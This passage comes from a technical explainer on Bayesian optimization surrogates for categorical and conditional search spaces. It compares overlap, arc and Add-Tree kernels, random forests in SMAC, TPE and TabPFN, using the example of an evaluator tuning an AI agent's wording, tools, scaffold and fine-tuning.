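| 4 | 0 | 0.32 |

The columns differ little, but the second is a product. Each factor equals $0.75 + 0.25\,\delta$, and multiplying four of them gives a term for each setting and each group of settings. Terms that depend on one setting account for 42% of the variance, terms that depend on two account for 21%, and terms that depend on three or four account for 5%. The remaining 32% comes from a constant that all configurations share.

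In the example with the new wording and the new tools, the transformed kernel predicts 53.5% for the combination, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. A result of 45% would be surprising but possible, and it would alter the surrogate's predictions for other combinations that include both changes.

The two kernels must be positive semi-definite, which means that no weighted sum of scores can have a negative variance. Carpintero Perez and colleagues appear to be mistaken in listing the kernels of Ru and colleagues and of Wan and colleagues among those that fail this condition. A kernel that gives 1 for equal options and 0 for different ones is valid, and so are weighted sums, products and exponentials of valid kernels. Wan and colleagues also prove that theirs is valid.

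### Kernels that turn out to be the same

If all the options of a setting share one length scale, one-hot encoding multiplies the correlation between two configurations by $e^{-1/\theta^2}$ when they differ in that setting. This is the transformed overlap kernel with $\ell/d$ written as $1/\theta^2$. The two give the same correlations on the 960 real configurations, so the transformed kernel can do better only if the software fits it or searches with it differently.

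The diffusion kernel looks more sophisticated. COMBO, a search method from 2019, puts every configuration on a graph, joins those that differ in one setting, and lets similarity spread along the connections the way heat would. But if every option of a setting is connected to every other, as is natural for unordered options, Carpintero Perez and colleagues show that the kernel has only two values per setting, one for equal options and one for different options:

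$$\frac{1 + (C - 1)e^{-\beta C}}{C} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1 - e^{-\beta C}}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of options and $\beta$ controls how far similarity spreads. For the four wordings, $\beta = 0.64$ gives a ratio of 0.75 between the two, which is the transformed overlap kernel once more.

With dictionary-based kernels, the software instead picks a set of reference configurations, counts how many settings separate each configuration from each reference, and feeds those counts to an ordinary numerical kernel. If the only reference is the default, a new wording and a new tool set are both one change away from it, so the kernel treats them as identical until another reference separates them. Such coincidences matter less with many settings and many references. Carpintero Perez and colleagues consider the method relevant only for problems with enough categorical settings that have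 few options each. An evaluator with four settings, one of them with 16 options, doesn't fit that description.

### Options that nobody has tried

Suppose the first ten tests use only wordings A and B. Under both the overlap kernel and the transformed kernel, two configurations that differ only in using wording C or wording D have the same correlation with every tested configuration. The surrogate therefore predicts the same score and uncertainty for both, even if C is wording A without a comma and D is a complete rewrite. Fitting the weights doesn't help, because each weight applies to a whole setting rather than to one of its options.

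Some kernels have a separate correlation for each pair of options, which takes 6 parameters for the four wordings and 120 for the 16 ways to fine-tune. The latent variable Gaussian process needs only 5 and 29, because it places each option at a point on a plane and lets the correlation fall with distance. Both kernels can learn from scores that A and B behave alike, but they can't learn anything about C until C is tested, because no score before then depends on C's correlations or its place in the plane.

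Scores can't show how an untried option relates to the others, so that information has to come from elsewhere. With nested kernels, the evaluator sorts the options into groups, with one level of correlation within a group and another between groups. If the evaluator puts an untried wording C in the same group as wording A, the predictions for C will follow A's scores, which helps only if the two wordings do score alike. Similarly, a kernel on embeddings of the prompt text helps only if wordings with similar embeddings score alike.

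When the groups are unknown, Carpintero Perez and colleagues estimate them by clustering the options on the mean and standard deviation of their scores. On a beam-bending problem with 12 shapes in three groups, this method found the right groups once it had nine samples per shape. Forty tests give an average of ten for each of four wordings, which might be enough if the scores were no noisier than in the beam problem, but only 2.5 for each of 16 ways to fine-tune.

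### CoCaBO and Casmopolitan

CoCaBO, a method by Ru and colleagues, searches spaces with both categorical and numerical settings. It chooses the categories with bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. Each categorical setting has its own bandit, which keeps a weight for every option and draws one at random with probabilities based on the weights. With the categories fixed, a Gaussian process picks the numerical settings. Each bandit then raises or lowers its weights based on the score of the whole configuration.

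Ru and colleagues use EXP3, a type of bandit that doesn't assume stable rewards. Rewards do change here, because a wording's score improves as the search finds better learning rates to go with it. But EXP3 needs many tests. They quote a bound of $2.63\sqrt{TN \ln N}$ on the total regret of one bandit with $N$ options after $T$ tests, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. For four wordings and 40 tests, the bound is 39 and the worst possible total is 40, so the bound rules out almost nothing. Each bandit also has a single weight per option, so it can't record that a wording works well only with a particular scaffold.

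The Gaussian process in CoCaBO uses all the scores, from every category. If $k_h$ is the overlap kernel on the categorical settings and $k_x$ a kernel on the numerical ones, the combined kernel is

$$k = (1 - \lambda)(k_h + k_x) + \lambda\, k_h k_x,$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The sum alone would give every wording the same curve over learning rates, shifted up or down. The product alone allows a different curve for each wording, but it is zero for two configurations that share no category, so early in the search it may have nothing to learn from. The mixture avoids both problems.

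To test the kernel, Ru and colleagues fitted it to 250 random points from each of six artificial functions and measured how well it predicted 100 others, over 20 repetitions. It did better than one-hot encoding on five of the six, but the gain was clear only on the two functions with separate numerical curves for different categories, which is the kind of structure the kernel suits. On the other four, which were derived from a standard test problem called the Ackley function, the two methods differed by less than one and a half standard errors. CoCaBO also found better configurations than the other methods on almost all of the search problems, but those searches used 24 random starting points and 200 further tests.

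Casmopolitan, by Wan and colleagues, does not use a bandit because, they argue, a bandit must try each option at least once, which becomes impossible when there are many combinations. The method fits a Gaussian process with the transformed kernel and searches only within a trust region, the set of configurations that differ from the best one so far, $h^*$, in at most $L$ settings. The region grows after a run of improvements and shrinks after a run of failures. When it reaches its minimum size, the search restarts at a new configuration, which a second Gaussian process chooses using the best results of the earlier rounds.

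In the example, a region contains 25 configurations when $L = 1$, 186 when $L = 2$, 600 when $L = 3$ and the whole space when $L = 4$. Casmopolitan's proof that it reaches a best configuration assumes that the surrogate is accurate inside a small enough region. This is a local smoothness assumption, so the landscape can be rugged elsewhere without violating it.

Wan and colleagues tested their method with and without each component. Their kernel generally did better than the overlap kernel. The trust region mattered most in problems with 80 and 200 settings. On a simulated pest-control problem with 25 settings, its advantage was barely significant ($p = 0.043$), so a space with four settings has little to gain from it. With the default values in Dreczkowski and colleagues' implementation, a region for four categorical settings would start at $L = 3$ and shrink only after 40 failures, so an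 evaluator with 40 tests would have none left to search a smaller region.

### How the kernels compare in tests

The largest comparison of searches with these kernels is the MCBO benchmark by Dreczkowski and colleagues. They built software in which the surrogate, the method for maximizing the acquisition function and the trust region are interchangeable parts. They combined these parts into 47 new algorithms and ran them alongside seven published ones and five methods without a surrogate, in over 4,000 runs. The ten tasks included designing antibodies, finding RNA sequences that fold into a given shape, simplifying logic circuits and tuning machine-learning models. Six tasks had only categorical settings, and four also had numerical ones. Each run started from 20 random configurations and tested 180 more. The benchmark compared the algorithms by their average rank.

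On the six categorical tasks, surrogates with the diffusion kernel and a linear regression with pairwise terms did significantly worse than surrogates with the overlap, transformed overlap or dictionary kernels. A kernel for strings of symbols was also among the better ones, and none of these four was significantly ahead of the others. The diffusion kernel's poor result is surprising because the kernel is equivalent to the transformed overlap kernel on unordered options. The more likely cause is that the software fits it differently, by averaging over ten sampled sets of parameters. If so, details of the fitting can matter as much as the choice of kernel.

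The transformed kernel had no clear advantage over the plain overlap kernel, even though at least one task, pest control, has strong interactions. Wan and colleagues did find an advantage in their ablations, which covered fewer problems. On the four mixed tasks, the dictionary kernel was significantly better than both, and Dreczkowski and colleagues suspect that it captured the interactions better.

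They also tested whether surrogates that predict better lead to better searches. They fitted each kernel to the first 150 results of a genetic algorithm's run, measured how well it predicted the last 50, and compared this with the best score found by a search using the same kernel. Prediction quality and best score were positively correlated, but less strongly when the software used local search to choose the next test.

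Methods without a surrogate were hard to beat. Simulated annealing, a random walk that gradually stops accepting worse configurations, did best on the antibody task, and a genetic algorithm did best on the RNA task. The comparison of individual categorical algorithms included six published Bayesian methods and the two best new ones. Only the two new ones ranked significantly above both the genetic algorithm and simulated annealing. They were the best of 42 on the same runs used for the significance test, so luck probably explains part of their lead. Both used a trust region, which improved average results in all ten tasks.

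The pest-control task has about $3 \times 10^{17}$ configurations, against 960 in the example, and every search had 200 tests. A genetic algorithm also needs many tests before it has good configurations to combine. So the benchmark suggests which kernels are worth trying, but it doesn't show whether a surrogate would succeed with 40 noisy tests in a small space.

Carpintero Perez and colleagues tested 23 kernels on prediction rather than search, using 42 datasets with 50 repetitions of each. Kernels with one correlation for all pairs of options made the worst predictions, along with those that used one-hot encoding. Nested kernels were clearly the best when the groups of options were known, and among the best when the groups were estimated. Kernels with a separate correlation for every pair also did well, but only after hours of fitting. They did much worse with the fitting software's default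 settings, which take minutes. Merging two categorical settings into one with more options generally made predictions worse, which is a reason not to treat rate and rank as one setting with 16 options.

These results conflict with the MCBO benchmark, where simple kernels were competitive, and the datasets behind these results may explain why. The 42 datasets are samples of different sizes from seven underlying functions, some of them with settings merged. Most of the categorical settings are really numeric, such as a borehole radius restricted to three values, and the others were constructed to fall into groups. Some options are therefore similar to each other, and a kernel that can learn those similarities will predict better. Instruction wordings may have no such structure, in which case the extra parameters would only fit noise.

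### Settings that do not always exist

We can split the fine-tuning setting into three parts: an on/off switch, a learning rate and a rank. Ordinary kernels need a value for every setting even when fine-tuning is off, so the easiest solution is to fill in defaults, such as the middle learning rate and rank 16.

Suppose an untuned configuration is recorded with a default rate and rank, the middle rate and rank 16, although it uses neither. Two tuned configurations have the same wording, tools and scaffold. The first uses the middle rate and rank 16, and the second uses the highest rate and rank 64. With the overlap kernel on six equally weighted settings, the untuned configuration agrees with the first on five settings and with the second on three, so the correlations are 0.83 and 0.5. If the untuned configuration scores 50% and the average is 40%, the surrogate predicts 48.3% for the first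 and 45% for the second. This difference comes only from the choice of defaults, and the two predictions would swap if the defaults were the highest rate and rank 64.

Filling in random values is worse. Two untuned configurations with the same wording, tools and scaffold are identical, but if their random values for rate and rank differ, the kernel gives them a correlation of 4/6. The search may then spend $184 testing the same configuration again.

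Another solution is to fit a separate Gaussian process to each branch, but this ignores everything the branches have in common. Only 60 of the 960 configurations are untuned, so ten random tests include at least one of them about half the time, and the Gaussian process for that branch would usually start with one score or none.

### The arc kernel

Hutter and Osborne (2013), in *A Kernel for Hierarchical Parameter Spaces*, solve the problem with geometry. For each conditional numerical setting, they place every configuration on a plane. If the setting is inactive, the configuration goes to the origin. If it is active with value $x$ in a range from $l$ to $u$, the configuration goes to a point on a circle around the origin with radius $\omega$, at the angle $\pi\rho x/(u - l)$. The range of values thus becomes an arc, and the distance between two configurations is the ordinary distance between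 their points:

- **Both inactive.** Both points are at the origin, so the distance is 0. Whatever values the software has stored for the setting have no effect.
- **One active.** One point is at the origin and the other on the circle, so the distance is $\omega$, whatever the active value is.
- **Both active.** Both points are on the circle, separated by the angle $\alpha = \pi\rho(x - x')/(u - l)$. By the law of cosines, the squared distance is $\omega^2 + \omega^2 - 2\omega^2\cos\alpha$, so the distance is $\omega\sqrt{2}\sqrt{1 - \cos\alpha}$.

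A standard kernel such as the squared exponential then turns the distance into a correlation. The result is always a valid kernel because the points lie in a Euclidean plane.

The parameter $\rho$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the value matters compared with whether the setting is active. At $\rho = 1/3$ the arc covers 60 degrees, and its two ends are as far from each other as they are from the origin. At $\rho = 1$ the arc is a half circle and its ends are twice as far apart. Take the five learning rates as evenly spaced along the arc, set $\omega = 1$, and choose the length scale so that an active and an inactive rate have a correlation of 0.75. The learning rate then contributes these factors:

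| Pair | $\rho = 1/3$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both without fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| One fine-tuned, one not | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Neighbouring rates | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Two steps apart | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Lowest and highest rate | 0.75 | 0.32 |

The full kernel multiplies the factors of all six settings. If the rank works the same way and the switch itself contributes 0.75, an untuned configuration has the same correlation, $0.75^3 = 0.42$, with each of its 15 fine-tuned versions, so none is arbitrarily favoured. But the kernel counts the same difference three times, once for the switch and once for each setting that depends on it. Hutter and Osborne mention this double counting and reduce it by defining $\omega$ as a product of weights, one for the setting and one for each setting above it. With $\omega = 0.5$ for rate and rank, the correlation rises to 0.65.

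They give a similar construction for conditional settings with unordered options. The distance is again 0 if both are inactive and $\omega$ if one is. For two different active options out of $m$, their embedding implies

$$\omega\,\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\rho}{\sqrt{1 + (m - 1)(1 - \rho)^2}}.$$

The formula in their paper lacks the square root in the denominator, so software should follow the embedding.

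The middle case may be wrong for learning rates. Fine-tuning with an extremely low rate barely changes the model, so its score should be close to the untuned model's, while a high rate can change the model a great deal. The arc kernel can't express this because it puts the untuned configuration at the centre of a circle, equally far from every learning rate. Equal distances are easier to defend for settings like the number of helpers, which have no value that amounts to "off".

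### The Add-Tree kernel

The other approach starts from an assumption about the scores. Ma and Blaschko (2020), in *Additive Tree-Structured Conditional Parameter Spaces in Bayesian Optimization*, arrange the settings in a tree. Settings that always exist are at the root, and each branch below a split holds the settings that exist only there. They assume that the score is a sum of one term for every point on the path from the root to the end of a branch. For fine-tuning,

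$$f_{\text{off}}(a) = g(a) + c, \qquad f_{\text{on}}(a, b) = g(a) + h(b),$$

where $a$ stands for wording, tools and scaffold, and $b$ for learning rate and rank. The terms $g$ and $h$ are independent Gaussian processes with kernels $k_g$ and $k_h$, and $c$ is an independent normal constant for the untuned branch.

The kernel follows from working out which terms two configurations share. Independent terms have a covariance of zero, so

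- two untuned configurations have covariance $k_g(a, a') + \mathrm{Var}(c)$,
- an untuned and a fine-tuned one have covariance $k_g(a, a')$,
- two fine-tuned ones have covariance $k_g(a, a') + k_h(b, b')$.

The middle line contains neither learning rate nor rank. Information passes between the two branches only through $g$, the term for the settings above the split.

Suppose $g$ accounts for half of the variance, and $c$ and $h$ account for the other half in their branches. An untuned configuration then has a correlation of 0.5 with each of its 15 fine-tuned versions. If it scores 50% and the average is 40%, the surrogate predicts 45% for each fine-tuned version, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points.

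The assumption is strong. Suppose wording A scores 50% and wording B scores 44%, both without fine-tuning and with the same tools and scaffold. The constant $c$ cancels, so $g$ differs by exactly 6 points. Add-Tree therefore predicts that A will also beat B by 6 points after fine-tuning, at every rate and rank, with no uncertainty apart from measurement noise. The arc kernel, with its correlation of 0.42 between the branches, predicts a lead of only 2.5 points and gives B some chance of winning.

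The more cautious prediction seems better for an evaluator. Fine-tuning produces a different model, and in the CORE-Bench comparison, different scaffolds suited Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Add-Tree will make a confident but wrong prediction about the best fine-tuned configuration if fine-tuning changes which wording works best, though otherwise it makes much better use of tests without fine-tuning, which take less compute.

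The tree also causes a difficulty in the example, where the number of helpers depends on the planner and, independently, the learning rate and rank depend on fine-tuning. Ma and Blaschko allow one split at each point of the tree, so one condition has to go below the other. If the planner comes first, the fine-tuning settings appear twice, under the single loop and under the planner, with separate terms. A good learning rate found with the single loop then gives no information about the learning rate to use with the planner.

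Their definition reserves the points of the tree for numerical settings and makes every categorical setting a split. The calculation above instead puts wording, tools and scaffold at the root, where an overlap kernel is a valid choice for $k_g$. Following the definition literally would put wordings A and B on different branches, and with no numerical setting above the split, a test of one would give no information about the other.

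When conditions are nested deeply, the tree greatly reduces the number of dimensions the kernel has to handle. In a tree of depth five with two branches at every split and one numerical setting at each node, a configuration uses only 5 numerical settings, while a kernel that ignored the structure would have to handle 46 dimensions.

There is much less evidence for these two kernels than for the categorical ones. Hutter and Osborne prove that the arc kernel is valid but report no experiments. None of the kernels in the MCBO benchmark handles conditional settings, and Wan and colleagues leave them to future work. Ma and Blaschko used Add-Tree to optimize an artificial function, compress and prune neural networks, and choose a network's activation functions. They report that it significantly outperformed an earlier method with linked Gaussian processes, as well as SMAC and TPE, two search methods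 that handle conditions without a Gaussian process. It is plausible that the contributions of different layers in a neural network roughly add up, but nobody has established that the effects of wording, scaffold and fine-tuning do.

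## Do tree-based surrogates need less smoothness?

Unlike Gaussian processes, tree-based surrogates don't require choosing a kernel. They use the measured scores to divide the space into regions, so two neighbouring configurations can get very different predictions if a boundary runs between them. In that sense they need less smoothness, but they need simple boundaries. A typical tree finds a boundary only if it shows up when scores are averaged over all but one setting.

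### How a random forest predicts a score

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the tested configurations into groups by asking one question at a time about their settings. Suppose eight tests gave these scores:

| | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Single loop | 38%, 42% | 34%, 38% |
| Planner | 52%, 56% | 48%, 52% |

The software builds a tree as follows:

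1. Measure how far the scores spread. The average is 45%, and the squared distances from it add up to 456.
2. Try every possible split into two groups. Splitting by scaffold gives averages of 38% and 52% and leaves a total of 64 within the groups. Splitting by fine-tuning gives 47% and 43% and leaves 424.
3. Keep the split that leaves the least, which here is the scaffold.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 within each group until the groups are too small to split again.

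If every final group, or leaf, must hold at least two tests, this tree's leaves are the four cells of the table. It predicts 54% for any untested planner configuration without fine-tuning, whatever its wording and tools.

One tree depends heavily on the particular tests it was built from, so a forest varies them. Each tree gets a random sample of the tests, drawn with replacement, and usually considers only a random subset of the settings at each split. With eight tests, any given test is missing from about a third of the trees. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) gives the resulting prediction and uncertainty for a set $B$ of trees, where $r(x)$ is the prediction of one tree:

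$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{r \in B} r(x), \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{|B| - 1}\sum_{r \in B}\big(r(x) - \hat\mu\big)^2.$$

If five trees predict 54%, 54%, 51%, 46% and 50%, the forest predicts 51% with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Expected improvement is then calculated as it is for a Gaussian process. If the best score so far is 56%, this candidate's expected improvement is about 0.1 points.

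SMAC works this way. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown introduced it in *Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration* to tune solvers for hard computational problems. According to *SMAC3* (Lindauer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2021), which describes the current version of the software, SMAC was the first Bayesian optimization method to use a random forest.

### Categories and inactive settings

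A split on an unordered setting divides its options into two sets, which can be done in 7 ways for four wordings and 32,767 ways for 16 ways to fine-tune. The software doesn't have to try them all, because if it ranks the options by average score, the best division always falls between two neighbours in the ranking. That leaves 3 candidates for the wordings and 15 for fine-tuning. Options with similar scores end up on the same side, even if their texts have nothing in common.

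Gaussian processes can do the same. *MOCA-HESP* (Ngo, Ha and colleagues, 2025) replaces each option with a number, such as its average score, so that an ordinary numerical kernel can be used. Hutter and colleagues also considered a kernel for SMAC and proved it valid, but made the forest the default. Their kernel gives the same correlations as the transformed overlap kernel that Wan and colleagues published in 2021.

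The ranking depends on how accurate the averages are. With 40 tests and 16 ways to fine-tune, each way gets 2.5 scores on average, and each score has a noise of about 5 points. A setting with 16 options also has many more chances than one with three to produce a split that looks good by luck. An option that nobody has tested has no average, so the software has to send it to one side of the split by an arbitrary rule.

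Conditional settings cause less trouble for trees than for ordinary kernels. *Auto-WEKA* (2012), a system that chooses a learning algorithm together with its settings, explains that SMAC fills in default values for inactive settings. With the overlap kernel, such defaults made an untuned configuration look more like some fine-tuned versions than others. But once a tree has separated fine-tuned from untuned configurations, all the untuned ones have the same stored learning rate and rank, so no later split among them can use those values.

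The defaults still matter in a tree that splits on the learning rate first. If the default is the middle rate and the split separates the two highest rates from the rest, the untuned configurations are grouped with those tuned at lower rates. Storing a value outside the real range, such as −1, lets a single split on the rate separate the untuned configurations from all the tuned ones.

### How SMAC spends its tests

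SMAC also saves money by testing each new candidate on a few tasks at a time instead of all 100 at once. It starts with one task that the best configuration so far has already attempted, and drops the candidate if the candidate does worse. Otherwise it runs two more tasks, then four more, and so on, comparing the two configurations on the same tasks each time. A candidate that SMAC drops after seven tasks costs about $13 instead of $184.

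Hutter and colleagues call this racing procedure aggressive because SMAC decides before the evidence is statistically significant. Suppose the candidate solves 50% of tasks and the best configuration so far solves 40%. If their results on a task are independent, there is a 20% chance that the candidate fails the first task and the other configuration solves it, in which case SMAC rejects the candidate.

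The forest can also learn from results on individual tasks. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (2022) describes how SMAC predicts a configuration's performance on a problem from features of both. An evaluator could describe each task by its length or subject and fit the forest to 4,000 task results instead of 40 scores. This helps if some configurations do better on certain kinds of task, but the data still cover only 40 configurations.

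SMAC chooses every second configuration at random, which protects the search when the forest is misleading. An evaluator who starts with 10 random tests and follows this rule for the other 30 would choose 25 of the 40 at random. Some of SMAC's success may therefore have little to do with its surrogate. Hutter and colleagues also built ROAR, a version that keeps the racing but chooses every candidate at random, and found it surprisingly effective.

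### What trees assume instead

A tree predicts one constant score for each leaf, so it assumes a few splits are enough to find regions with similar scores. It makes no assumption about how much scores differ between regions, so it needs only one split to represent a jump like the one in Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score with a new scaffold.

Trees do badly when each setting adds its own amount to the score, a case the overlap kernel handles well. In the example of 960 configurations, the overlap kernel then needs 25 numbers: an average, 3 for the wordings, 2 for the tools, 4 for the scaffolds and 15 for fine-tuning. If all these effects differ, an exact tree needs a separate leaf for each configuration. Averaging many trees gives a finer approximation than one tree can, but 40 tests are too few to fit anything close to 960 leaves.

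A forest also never predicts a score above the highest one measured, because every prediction is an average of measured scores. If the effects of the new wording and new tools in the earlier example add up, the combination scores 58%, as the overlap kernel predicts, but the forest predicts at most 50%. The search may still test the combination next, but only because the trees' predictions for it differ.

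### Two scaffolds and two tool sets

Interactions are supposed to be the strength of trees, since each split can depend on the ones before it. Here is an interaction that a tree can represent exactly but may fail to find:

| | Tool set 1 | Tool set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Planner | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The four scores' squared distances from their average of 40% add up to 400. Splitting by scaffold leaves a 30 and a 50 on each side, so the total is still 400, and the same is true of splitting by tool. The software chooses each split greedily, without checking what the next one could achieve, so neither split appears to help. If it stops when no split reduces the total, it predicts 40% for all four combinations. If it splits anyway, the next split on each side separates the 30 from the 50.

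With more settings in the data, some other split will usually look slightly better by chance. The tree then splits on, say, the wording, and after two such splits each group has only about 10 of the 40 tests left for finding the real pattern.

Random sampling helps the forest somewhat, because most samples contain some combinations more often than others, which gives the first split some value. If each combination has one noise-free test, the trees are fully grown, and the software splits even when the gain is zero, the forest predicts 36.25% for the two weak combinations and 43.75% for the two strong ones. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 7.5.

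The predictions are worse when the planner with tool set 2 hasn't been tested. Its true score is 30%. From the other three scores, the forest predicts about 49%, the transformed overlap kernel, with a correlation of 0.75 for each changed setting, predicts 61%, and the overlap kernel predicts 70%. The forest comes closest because it can't predict above 50%, a limit that hurt its prediction when the effects added up.

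### Uncertainty far from the tests, and tree-ensemble kernels

Suppose the evaluator has tested only the two lowest of the five learning rates. Any split on the rate must lie between those two, so the three higher rates always fall on the same side as the second-lowest. The forest therefore gives them the same prediction and uncertainty as the second-lowest, even though a very high rate can ruin a model. A Gaussian process with an ordinary numerical kernel would become less certain as the rate moved away from the tested ones.

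In an even simpler case, all ten tests score 40%. Every tree then predicts 40% everywhere, so the standard deviation across trees is zero for all 950 untested configurations. Expected improvement is therefore also zero, and the surrogate provides no guidance on what to test next.

Tree-ensemble kernels address this by combining the two kinds of surrogate. *Tree ensemble kernels for Bayesian optimization with known constraints over mixed-feature spaces* (2022) first trains a set $\mathcal{T}$ of gradient-boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. The correlation between two configurations is then the share of trees that put both in the same leaf:

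$$k(x, x') = \sigma_0^2\,\frac{\text{number of trees in which } x \text{ and } x' \text{ share a leaf}}{|\mathcal{T}|},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ sets the overall variance. A Gaussian process with this kernel produces the predictions. If two configurations share a leaf in 75 of 100 trees, their correlation is 0.75, the value that the overlap kernel gave to any two configurations differing only in wording. But this 0.75 comes from the scores.

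If a candidate shares a leaf with each of three tested configurations in a third of the trees, and those three never share a leaf with one another, its variance is $1 - 3 \times (1/3)^2 = 2/3$ of the original. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.82 of the original, even if all three scored 40%, in which case a forest's standard deviation would be zero.

The untested learning rates remain a problem. If the highest rate shares every leaf with the second-lowest, their correlation is 1, and the Gaussian process is equally certain about both. The kernel also depends on the trees finding the right splits, so it can miss the interaction between scaffolds and tools for the same reason a forest can. The same few scores determine both the kernel and the predictions, which could make the surrogate overconfident after only ten tests.

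### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) doesn't predict scores. It estimates where good configurations are common and bad ones are rare. It is the method behind the tuning packages Hyperopt and Optuna, and MIPROv2, a tool for optimizing prompts, applies it to candidate instructions and examples. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, describes the steps:

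1. Sort the tests by score and put the best share $\gamma$, for example 15%, in a good group and the rest in a bad group.
2. Estimate a probability density for each group, $\ell(x)$ for the good one and $g(x)$ for the bad one. A Parzen estimator does this by placing a small bump of probability on every tested configuration and adding up the bumps.
3. Draw candidates at random from $\ell$.
4. Test the candidate with the highest ratio $\ell(x)/g(x)$.

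For a categorical setting with $C$ options, the bump gives a probability of $1 - b$ to the tested option and $b/(C - 1)$ to each of the others. Take 20 tests with four wordings and $b = 0.2$. The good group has 3 tests, which use wordings A, A and B. In the bad group, A occurs 3 times, B 4 times, and C and D 5 times each. TPE also adds one uniform bump to each group, so that no option has a probability near zero:

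| Wording | Density in good group | Density in bad group | Ratio | Chance of a top-15% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 30% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 18% |
| C | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 7% |
| D | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 7% |

The last column follows from the ratio $r$ by Bayes' theorem, as $\gamma r/(\gamma r + 1 - \gamma)$. TPE therefore ranks candidates by their probability of improving on a threshold. This ranking ignores the size of the improvement and keeps the search close to good results. TPE also doesn't estimate the score itself, so an evaluator can't use it to judge how well an untested configuration would do.

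Three good tests are little evidence for 30%. The kernel also treats all other options as equally similar to the tested one. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator Can Solve Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization More Efficiently* (2025) argues that this makes the search very inefficient in combinatorial spaces.

### Independent settings and the multivariate version

The basic version of TPE estimates a separate density for each setting and multiplies them. The multivariate version multiplies within each tested configuration first and then averages over the $N$ configurations in the group:

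$$\prod_{d}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} k_d(x_d, x_{n,d})\Big) \quad\text{against}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\prod_{d} k_d(x_d, x_{n,d}),$$

where $k_d$ is the bump for setting $d$. Basic TPE uses the left-hand formula because it makes conditional settings easy. The density for the learning rate comes only from tests with fine-tuning on, and the other tests simply don't count toward it. The cost is that TPE loses all information about which options occurred together.

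In the example with two scaffolds and two tool sets, the good group contains the single loop with tool set 2 and the planner with tool set 1. Each scaffold and each tool set occurs once in the good group and once in the bad group, so basic TPE gives every combination a ratio of 1. With $b = 0.2$ and no uniform bump, the multivariate version gives the two good combinations a ratio of 0.34/0.16, about 2.1, and the two bad ones 0.47. It will therefore favor the good pairs when it tries new wordings.

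The multivariate formula needs a value for every setting, so it can't handle conditional settings directly. Optuna has an option that solves this by running TPE separately on each set of active settings, using only the tests with exactly those settings. The 960 configurations then fall into four parts:

| | Configurations | Expected share of 40 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single loop, no fine-tuning | 12 | 0.5 |
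| Planner, no fine-tuning | 48 | 2 |
| Single loop, fine-tuning | 180 | 7.5 |
| Planner, fine-tuning | 720 | 30 |

The first two parts would have almost no data, and what TPE learned about wordings in the largest part wouldn't carry over to them.

### How the surrogates compare in tests

*An Evaluation of Sequential Model-Based Optimization for Expensive Blackbox Functions* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2013) compared SMAC with CMA-ES, a leading evolutionary method, on standard test functions. With 10 tests per setting (forty tests for four settings, for example), SMAC did better in most cases, but CMA-ES gained more when the budget rose to 100 per setting. The functions were continuous, so the result has little bearing on searches over wordings and tools.

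Lindauer and colleagues report that SMAC's forests tend to do much better than the TPE models in BOHB, a rival method, and illustrate this with three tuning problems of six to nine settings. By contrast, Watanabe compared his tuned version of TPE with SMAC, random search and several other methods, and SMAC wasn't the best on any of the benchmark sets. Each paper comes from developers of one of the competing methods. BOHB is also a weak representative of TPE for categorical settings, since it computes the width of their bumps as if the categories were numbers.

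HEBO, a Gaussian-process method that won a 2020 optimization challenge, was TPE's strongest competitor in Watanabe's comparison. It consistently beat TPE except on problems with 30 dimensions, where it took 2.5 hours to choose 200 configurations. That delay hardly matters when each test costs $184. TurBO, which uses a Gaussian process with one-hot encoding and a trust region, did relatively badly on discrete problems with categorical settings. So whether a Gaussian process beats trees on such problems depends on the rest of the method.

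He also ran 1,024 versions of TPE on 51 problems, with 200 tests per run, to see which design choices matter. The multivariate version did better on nearly all the problems. On the artificial functions with five dimensions, the choice of whether to use it accounted for 24% of the importance of the seven design choices after 50 tests and 51% after 200. On eight tasks of tuning small neural networks, it accounted for only 1% after 50 tests. An evaluator with 40 tests probably gains little from the multivariate version.

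There is little evidence about conditional settings. Watanabe's tests and the MCBO benchmark cover only spaces without them. The remaining evidence is Ma and Blaschko's comparison of their own Add-Tree kernel with SMAC and TPE.

### Pretrained tabular models

The newest alternative is to skip fitting a surrogate. TabPFN is a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. Given a table of tested configurations and their scores, it predicts a probability distribution for the score of each new configuration. *GIT-BO* (2025) uses it to compute the mean and variance for thousands of candidates in one pass, without refitting as new scores come in. TabPFN accepts categories and missing values without special preparation, so an inactive learning rate can stay blank. Its assumptions about similarity come from the artificial tables, and nobody has established that the scores of language-model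 configurations resemble the data in those tables.

In *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual surrogate in existing search methods with TabPFN. On continuous problems with 10 to 100 dimensions, TabPFN led to better average results than a Gaussian process in 82 of 87 cases. On 30 problems that mixed continuous and discrete settings, TabPFN did significantly worse than a specialized surrogate on 21 and better on only 3. The specialized surrogate predicts from distances that combine whether discrete options match with how much numerical values differ. It also predicted scores more accurately than TabPFN on most of these problems, so the search method alone doesn't explain the gap.

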